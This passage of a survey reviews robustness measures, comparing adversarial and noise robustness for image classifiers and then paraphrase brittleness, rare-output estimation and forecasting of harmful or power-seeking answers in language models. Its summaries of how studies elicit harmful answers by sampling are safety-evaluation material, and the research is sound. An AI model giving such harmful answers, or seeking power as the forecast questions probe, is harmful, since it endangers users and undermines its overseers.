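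On clean images, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line expected for a flat decision boundary. Its nearest errors were further away than expected from its error rate in noise. Training on noise had more effect on σ, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance to the nearest error.

The adversarially trained MNIST network mentioned in the previous section is a more extreme exception. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The network appears to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. If the dividing line is at 0.5, changing a black pixel by less than 0.5 has no effect. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at σ = 0.3 it raises about one pixel in twenty by more than 0.5.

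### One phenomenon or two?

Ford and colleagues describe adversarial examples and errors under noise as two forms of the same phenomenon. Sutton and colleagues say that noise is an inefficient way to detect or remove adversarial examples. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the amount of noise. The table gives the failure probability for a flat boundary by the ratio of the noise's typical length to the distance to the boundary.

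| Noise length ÷ distance to the boundary | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 24 | 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

Sutton and colleagues test noise up to ten times the length of the attack. Ford and colleagues increase the noise until 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified. If the decision boundary is flat, the noise is then 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, and 167 times as long on ImageNet. The same network can therefore make no errors under noise in the first experiment and have a steady error rate in the second.

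Sutton and colleagues check whether a sample of noisy images contains a failure, while Ford and colleagues use an error rate to estimate the distance from the original image to the nearest failure. That failure is typically much closer to the original than the noisy images that fail. Ford and colleagues don't need exponentially many draws, because they can increase σ until errors are common. But their estimate relies on the boundary being nearly flat all the way from the noisy images to the original.

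Researchers still disagree about when that extrapolation is safe. It worked well on average for ordinary and noise-trained networks but less well for adversarially trained ones, whose robustness people most want to measure. Noise errors alone don't show how well it works for a particular network. An evaluator has to run an attack to find out, so the noise test can't replace the attack.

The groups also disagree about training on Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly lowered accuracy and didn't significantly reduce the share of images their attack could fool.

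### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues proposed using noise to check whether a defence works, which doesn't require estimating exact distances. They tested several published ImageNet defences that alter an image before or during classification, for example by reducing its colour depth, compressing it or resizing it at random. Researchers had already shown that these defences mask gradients instead of increasing the distance from an image to the nearest error. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have exposed the problem earlier.

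Testing a defence in noise is useful because it needs no gradients. If the defence moves a nearly flat boundary away from the image, errors in noise must become rarer. A large reported gain against attacks is therefore suspect if there is no gain in noise.

However, this check can't establish whether a network is robust. The adversarially trained MNIST network would fail it despite resisting small changes, while a network trained on noise will usually pass even if an attack can easily fool it. The check is a quick way to find reasons to examine a defence more closely, but that examination still has to include a strong attack.

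### What training on noise can achieve

Part of the disagreement about noise training comes from how each group measures success. Sutton and colleagues count an image as susceptible if their attack succeeds at any tested length up to 5, so a network whose nearest failure moved from 0.5 to 2 would get the same score. They also used some very strong noise, with a typical length of up to 32 on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

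Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a much larger benefit from training with Gaussian noise under favourable conditions. They generated 60 × 60 images of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. Because a program drew and labelled the curves, they could train on 66 million correctly labelled images without repeats. The network was 98.75% accurate on undisturbed test images but only 12.86% accurate under a PGD attack of L2 length 0.15. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%.

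The flat-boundary formula suggests why this worked. A distance of 0.15 is 1.9 times the σ used in training, so a flat boundary closer than that causes errors in at least 3% of noisy copies, often enough for training to correct them. An L∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can move an image an L2 distance of 1.74, about 22 times the same σ. Noise would practically never cross a flat boundary that far away, so training would have no errors to correct. By this reasoning, noise training can remove failures within a few σ of an image but offers little protection beyond that.

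The amount of data matters too. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise at σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had at least a one in a thousand chance of being misclassified under noise. Kindermans and Staats don't expect their result to scale indefinitely. When they doubled the resolution and the length of the attack, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%, even with noise training.

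### Training methods compared in PRBench

PRBench (Zhang and colleagues, revised 2026) compares 13 training methods on a much larger scale, with 229 models across ten architectures and seven datasets. The table gives some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.1 |
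|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 82.32% |
| Worst share of the noise | 89.91% | about 0% | 98.67% | 78.62% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 96.54% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 97.01% |

The third method, by Robey and colleagues, trains on the draws with the highest loss. KL-PGD chooses adversarial examples that change the network's output probabilities as much as possible. AT-PR looks for adversarial examples surrounded by a large region of other failures, so that removing them also reduces the failure probability.

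Adversarial training improved both measures, while training on noise improved only probabilistic robustness. Adversarial training gave higher probabilistic robustness than noise training even when the test noise was the type used in noise training. Under Gaussian noise at radius 0.1, the PGD-trained network had a probabilistic robustness of 94.5%, compared with 83.42% for a network trained on Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness without any added method, and they suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

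But these scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so they don't reflect the main drawback of adversarial training, which is lower accuracy on images without noise. Multiplying each score by the accuracy without noise gives the share of all cases in which the network is correct both with and without noise.

| Training | Right before and after noise, radius 0.03 | Right before and after noise, radius 0.1 |
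|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 84.5% |

At the smaller radius, the noise-trained network is about ten percentage points more accurate than the PGD-trained one, and even ordinary training does better than both adversarial methods. At the larger radius, adversarial training is ahead. Under Gaussian noise at radius 0.1, the PGD-trained network's lead over the network trained on that noise shrinks from 11 points to little more than one. Someone who expects only weak noise and no attacker would therefore lose accuracy by using adversarial training.

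The choice of attack also matters. In the benchmark, the network trained on the worst share of the noise was 33.45% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. A gap this large suggests that the training made the gradients less useful to PGD without removing the adversarial examples.

Training with uniform noise also took only 3 seconds per pass through the training data, no longer than ordinary training, while PGD took 30 seconds and AT-PR took 160. Noise-based training also had a smaller gap between results on training and test images. For probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03, the gap was 4.83 points with uniform noise and 11.4 with PGD. These gaps can't come from the scores in the first table, since adding 11.4 to 99.63 gives more than 100%. They would fit scores that count all images, in which case they partly reflect the ordinary gap in accuracy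 between training and test images.

### Giving up robustness to attacks for robustness to noise

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that improves probabilistic robustness beyond standard adversarial training, but with a trade-off. Its lead author is a different Zhang, though both co-authors also worked on PRBench. The method generates adversarial examples with a mixture of gradient steps and random noise, then gives less weight to those with the highest loss to stop the network from concentrating on extreme failures that random noise would seldom hit.

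The table compares it with standard PGD training and with whichever other method had the highest probabilistic robustness at a noise scale of 0.2.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 44.94% | 77.03% |
| | CLP | 83.23% | 43.34% | 78.77% |
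| | New method | 82.44% | 30.51% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55% | 22.00% | 58.99% |
| | MART | 42.61% | 21.15% | 66.51% |
| | New method | 49.95% | 15.98% | 67.12% |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness on both datasets, with both architectures and at all four noise scales. At scale 0.2, it led the next best method by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and some of the smaller leads could be due to chance in training. Its losses under attack were much larger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it scored 3.6 points higher than PGD training under noise but more than 14 points lower under attack.

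These scores also exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, since otherwise they could not exceed its accuracy on undisturbed images. On CIFAR-100, this exclusion makes MART look almost as good as the new method, although MART's accuracy on undisturbed images is about seven percentage points lower.

The gain is more certain than the explanation for it. If the gain comes from giving extreme examples less weight, doing so should also help when added to ordinary PGD training. It did with WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, where probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 rose from 58.99% to 62.21%, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, probabilistic robustness fell slightly at all four noise scales.

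In the same experiments, the two measures differed even more for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack. Its probabilistic robustness at scale 0.1 was 88.88%, compared with 49.82% for ordinary training, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. PRBench's finding that adversarial training improves both measures therefore depends on using a strong enough attack during training.

### Fog, contrast and compression

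Better results under noise and attacks don't guarantee better results under other disturbances. Ford and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on a CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. Each of the first four rows of the table is an average over the five severities of one corruption, and the overall average leaves out Gaussian noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
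|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Both methods improve the overall average but do much worse than ordinary training on severe fog and contrast corruptions. One plausible reason is that these corruptions shrink the differences between pixels, and both methods make the network less sensitive to small differences. An evaluator who tested only noise and attacks would miss this loss.

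Image compression can also change the result of a noise test. Ford and colleagues evaluated a noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise to the images in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Averaged over all five severities, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on the images in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published files. Compression removed most of the benefit by making the noise slightly different from the noise used in training.

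## Applying the measures to language models

The measures in earlier sections require inputs to be lists of numbers and predictions to come from a fixed list of labels. A language model takes a text prompt and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers can't change a word by 1/255, as they can a pixel value, and two differently worded answers can both be right. They therefore have to choose what counts as a small change to a text and when two answers count as the same.

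### Neighbourhoods of a text

The nearest equivalent of a norm is edit distance. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. On a keyboard with 95 characters, a 100-character prompt has about 19,000 neighbours one edit away and well over 100 million two edits away. A few edits to single characters cover most typing errors, but researchers also use other neighbourhoods:

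- **Synonyms.** Some words change to near equivalents and the sentence structure stays the same.
- **Formatting.** Spacing, punctuation or layout changes, but the words don't.
- **Paraphrases.** The whole request changes its wording but keeps its meaning.
- **Embedding balls.** A model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and a norm ball around these vectors works much like one around an image. Gradient attacks can search it, but almost no point in the ball corresponds to a text that anyone could type. A failure there may be unreachable, and a small ball may contain no text except the original.

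Edit distance does not reliably measure changes in meaning. Adding "not" to "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" changes one word but reverses the correct answer. Rephrasing the question as "What fungi can a person consume without harm?" changes nearly every word but leaves the correct answer the same. The nearest prompt with a different answer may therefore be one where the answer should differ. Even among prompts with the same meaning, it is unclear whether two typing errors are a smaller change than a complete rewording, so most studies test a list of variants rather than measure the distance to the nearest failure.

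Researchers then have to check that the variants keep the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. A language model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate classifier checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

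Small error rates in this check matter more for a worst-case measure than for an average. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning, independently of one another, about a third of sets of ten paraphrases contain at least one that does. A model that answered every question correctly as worded could then appear to fail on a third of the sets, although its average accuracy would fall by only 4 points. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several judges and stricter rules, and their conclusions didn't change.

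### When two answers are the same

Evaluators usually reduce long answers to a few labels. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues use "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". For mathematics, they treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

Random sampling causes a further difficulty. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If any different answer counted as a failure, the unchanged prompt would often fail at distance zero, making pointwise robustness zero.

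One solution is deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has a single answer. This isolates the effect of the wording but doesn't describe a product that samples its answers. The alternative is to estimate each prompt's probability of failure and count the prompt as failing if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

### Average and worst-case accuracy over wordings

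Suppose a model answers nine of ten paraphrases of a prompt correctly. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case correctness is 0 because one wording fails. An eleventh paraphrase could raise or lower the average but could never raise the worst case. As with attacks on images, a finite list therefore gives only an upper limit on worst-case correctness, and studies that use lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

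Evaluators can define the worst case over many prompts as the format with the lowest average accuracy, or they can find the worst format separately for each question. The table shows three ways for a model to reach 90% average accuracy on 100 questions in ten formats.

| Where the errors fall | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst format | Questions right in every format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question fails in one format, with ten failures per format | 90% | 90% | 0% |
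| Every question fails in the same format | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten questions fail in every format | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, no choice of format would improve the score, and a test of whole formats would make the model look stable. Ratios of averages have the same weakness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines an agent's prompt robustness as its accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals. An agent gets a perfect ratio of 1 if it fails on some tasks with the original wording and on the same number of different tasks with the paraphrases.

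Early studies found that prompt format had very large effects on accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tested 320 formats on 53 tasks and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 percentage points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models' figures aren't strictly comparable because the study scored their answers differently.

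*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) instead varied the wording of individual requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst wordings, 45.48 points lower than with the best. The study found no reliable way to predict which wording would be worst, so evaluators had to test them all.

### Results for newer models

Faghih and colleagues measured the average and the worst case for 13 models with deterministic decoding. The table gives some of their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last two columns show how many questions each model answered correctly in at least one wording and in every wording, respectively.

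| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

Paraphrasing lowers GPT-4.1's average accuracy by less than 3 points, but of the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, it got 23% wrong in at least one other wording. Qwen-3 32B did better on both measures when it wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, though it still answered 18% of the questions correctly in some wordings and not in others. Each row is based on 275 to 405 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

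Errors can also cancel out almost exactly. The second-smallest Qwen-3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was right on 16.9% of the questions both in the original wording and when its most common label over all wordings counted as its answer. Yet the two labels differed for 23.1% of the questions. About 5.7% of the questions went from correct to not correct, about 5.7% went the other way, and the other 12% or so moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

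*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025, along with several open models. It applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the necessary information. For each group, the table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy under the most harmful change, averaged over the benchmarks.

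| Model | Typing errors and spacing within the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors hurt the large commercial models about as much as the small open ones. The near-zero drops for paraphrases don't contradict Faghih and colleagues, because these figures are the worst averages across questions, not the worst results for each question. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier for another model to read than one written by a person.

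To find errors that move between questions, they split the variance of correctness into two parts:

Var(correct) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Their brittleness score is the part within questions divided by the total. In the earlier table of 100 questions, the score is 100% for the first two rows and 0% for the third, although average accuracy is 90% in all three. For real models, the score reached about 50%. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the score also includes any randomness in the answers, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

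The most harmful prompt format differs between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared prose, plain lists, tables and markdown in very long prompts. The plain format was the worst for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000. For Gemini Flash, the ranking changed when the prompt grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. A worst case measured on one model at one length therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model or length.

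Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and to scoring by the probabilities a model assigns to listed answers. They conclude that modern models are more robust to changes in the template than researchers had believed.

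This is a serious objection to the 2023 figures, which relied on both kinds of scoring. It may also apply in part to Brittlebench, where models have to reply with an answer letter. It is less convincing against the TruthfulQA results, because Faghih and colleagues graded answers by meaning instead of exact wording, and reworded the questions rather than a template around them. Still, one grading mistake is enough to remove a question from the last column of their table.

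### Estimating rare outputs

Ten paraphrases can reveal failures that happen one time in ten, but a model that serves millions of people may also produce failures that happen once in a million prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss them. As with random noise on images, seeing no failures in n draws shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem on small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model's most probable next token, given a random prompt, was a particular target token. They used 4.3 billion random prompts to establish the targets' probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simply counting how often the target appeared would usually give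 an estimate of zero.

Their first approach is importance sampling. It draws prompts from a distribution q in which the target output is more common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution,

Pr[target] = average over draws from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the target appears, otherwise 0).

For example, suppose the target appears exactly when a prompt begins with a certain token, which happens with probability one in a million. If q raises that probability to one half, about 500 of 1,000 draws produce the target. Each is weighted by 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or one in a million.

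One version of the method adjusts the token probabilities separately at each position in the prompt. The other changes whole prompts step by step, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together. If either version finds no prompts that produce the target, it too returns zero.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such a prompt. It records the model's internal signals on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to rarer ones. The better of two versions splits each recorded signal into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n prompts give n² artificial signals, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 prompts. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

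Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p by p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score penalises underestimating the risk more than overestimating it. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombined signals, and both beat simple counting. Adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and changing whole prompts worked better on the larger ones.

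These experiments are far from a real deployment. The tokens in each prompt were independent, and the output was a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes a long answer or a series of actions. Neither estimation method is dependable for the rarest targets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that importance sampling over prompts often returns zero for these targets, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate their probabilities.

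### Rare answers to a single prompt

Wu and Hilton's probability comes from the choice of prompt, but a fixed prompt can also occasionally produce a harmful answer when its answers are sampled randomly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by comparing one deterministic answer with 10,000 random answers for each of 313 harmful requests.

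| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column calls for caution because another language model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear in the column even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The large differences between models suggest that judging errors alone don't explain the results, but the exact percentages are accurate only if the judge very rarely labels harmless answers as harmful.

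Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

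A test using this less compute-intensive estimate covered 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even an accurate estimate of one prompt's failure probability is therefore weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict risks in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is

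1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Often, though, most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The largest value in a deployment is usually larger than any in the test, simply because there are more prompts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate it as follows:

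1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of n, where 1/n is the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to the number of prompts in the deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, which also underlies the CLEVER score for images, gives reason to expect a straight line. On such a line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose that the top 1% of 1,000 test prompts have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. The exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, for the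 worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

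The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other texts with the same content. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the harmful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also applied it to multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no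 test prompt had reached a probability of one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while commercial models answer billions of prompts. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, which fails if users change their habits or adversaries adapt. Deliberate search finds failures that ordinary sampling misses, so a forecast based on ordinary prompts isn't an upper bound on the failures an adversary could find.

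### Certificates for text

Some methods can prove that a text classifier's label won't change within a given edit distance. One adapts randomised smoothing, replacing Gaussian noise with random deletion. It deletes each token with probability d, classifies many shortened copies and returns the most common label. If someone edits r tokens, there is a chance of dʳ that the random deletion removes all of them, in which case the edit has no effect. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the resulting bound for substitutions. If the top label has a share p of the votes on the original text, its share on the edited text is at least

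p − 1 + dʳ.

The label is certain to keep its majority as long as this exceeds one half. Even if the vote is unanimous (p = 1), this guarantee requires dʳ to exceed one half, which severely limits r.

| Share of tokens deleted | Most substitutions a certificate can cover | Tokens left, on average, from a text of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 6 | 20 |
| 95% | 13 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 2 |

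Guarantees against more edits require deleting so much of the text that the classifier may no longer identify the subject. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 90% vote lowers the limit from six substitutions to four. The vote shares are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, as with images.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids sampling by bounding how much a classifier's scores can change with each edit, as slope bounds do for images. The method needs only one run of the network and gives a deterministic guarantee, but it applies to convolutional classifiers, which are simpler than current language models. Of the verification methods the paper compares, only this one could certify an edit distance greater than 1.

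Certificates that cover only a few edits can account for some typing errors, but most paraphrases change more words. These certificates also apply to a single label for a whole text, such as its topic, and not to a long answer. They also cover edits that change the meaning. For example, a certificate for one inserted word guarantees the same label when that word is "not", even if the insertion changes the correct label.

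## What each measure says about failures in use

A robustness score predicts failures in use only if the test disturbs inputs the way they will be disturbed in practice. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, whereas sensor noise produces them only by chance. Many systems also run in conditions their designers never modelled, and neither measure covers those well.

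| Source of disturbance | Measure that bears on the risk | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who can search | Robust accuracy, or certified accuracy where a proof is possible | Changes outside the norm ball and, without a proof, stronger attacks |
| Sensor noise with a known distribution | Noise accuracy and per-input failure probability under that distribution | Other distributions, and failures too rare for the number of draws |
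| Conditions nobody modelled | None directly, though tests on many corruptions allow a rough comparison | Every condition outside the test |

Even in the first row, robust accuracy can overstate how well a network resists attack, because it is an average over test images and an attacker can often choose the starting image. The best CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of at most 73.71%. If an attacker has ten images that behave like random test images, the chance that the network resists attack on all ten is at most 0.7371¹⁰, or about 5%.

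A worst-case test gives some indirect evidence about unmodelled conditions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a powerful adversary can't cause a failure, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to cause one either. This argument applies only to disturbances the adversary was allowed to use. Mud on a lens moves an image far outside any usual norm ball, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested was much less accurate on foggy images than an ordinarily trained one.

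### The objection that attackers ignore norm balls

The usual attack test assumes someone who receives a random image and may change every pixel slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable and found no compelling example. The attackers they describe have much more freedom:

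- Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can compose the message from scratch.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every network. An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so it makes this attack easier.

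Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that were not confined to the ball. Their target was the leading MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels, leaving a narrow margin around the digit untouched. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried a cruder attack that required no knowledge of the network, drawing a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

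Those results come from one network and simple images. The same paper's evidence from physical objects is more anecdotal. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs fooled it with everyday objects, and earlier researchers had fooled classifiers with altered stop signs, though the alterations were easy to see. These cases show that robustness inside a ball need not extend outside it, but they don't measure how often any deployed system fails.

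Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors' suggestion that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. He argues that volume is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other networks. He would choose between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a network trained to resist attacks was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

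The same calculation can be done with the PRBench results for CIFAR-10. If a share a of the inputs come from an attacker, the ordinary network is right on 94.85% × (1 − a) of them, since it fails under every attack. The network trained with KL-PGD is right on 87.55% × (1 − a) + 44.77% × a, which is higher once a exceeds about 14%. This calculation counts all errors equally, so the threshold would be lower if a successful attack did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

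### The reply that norm balls are a minimal test

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm balls don't match real threats, but say a network that fails inside one will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise call robustness in a norm ball a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. They add that nobody can formally define which images mean the same thing to people, whereas a norm ball is precise enough for a proof.

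The reply is strongest when the attacker supplies a digital file, such as an image uploaded to a content filter. An attacker who can make large changes to a file can also make small ones, and so can produce every failure in the ball. The reply is weaker when the attacker has to act through a camera. A sticker can't set each pixel to an exact value, and the angle and lighting change from frame to frame, so the attacker may be unable to produce some failures in the ball. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They describe the norm-ball attacker as both too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel.

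Making a network robust throughout a small ball around an input can lower its ordinary accuracy, so it seems reasonable to count a failure in that ball heavily against a system that accepts files from strangers, and less against one whose inputs come only from its own sensors.

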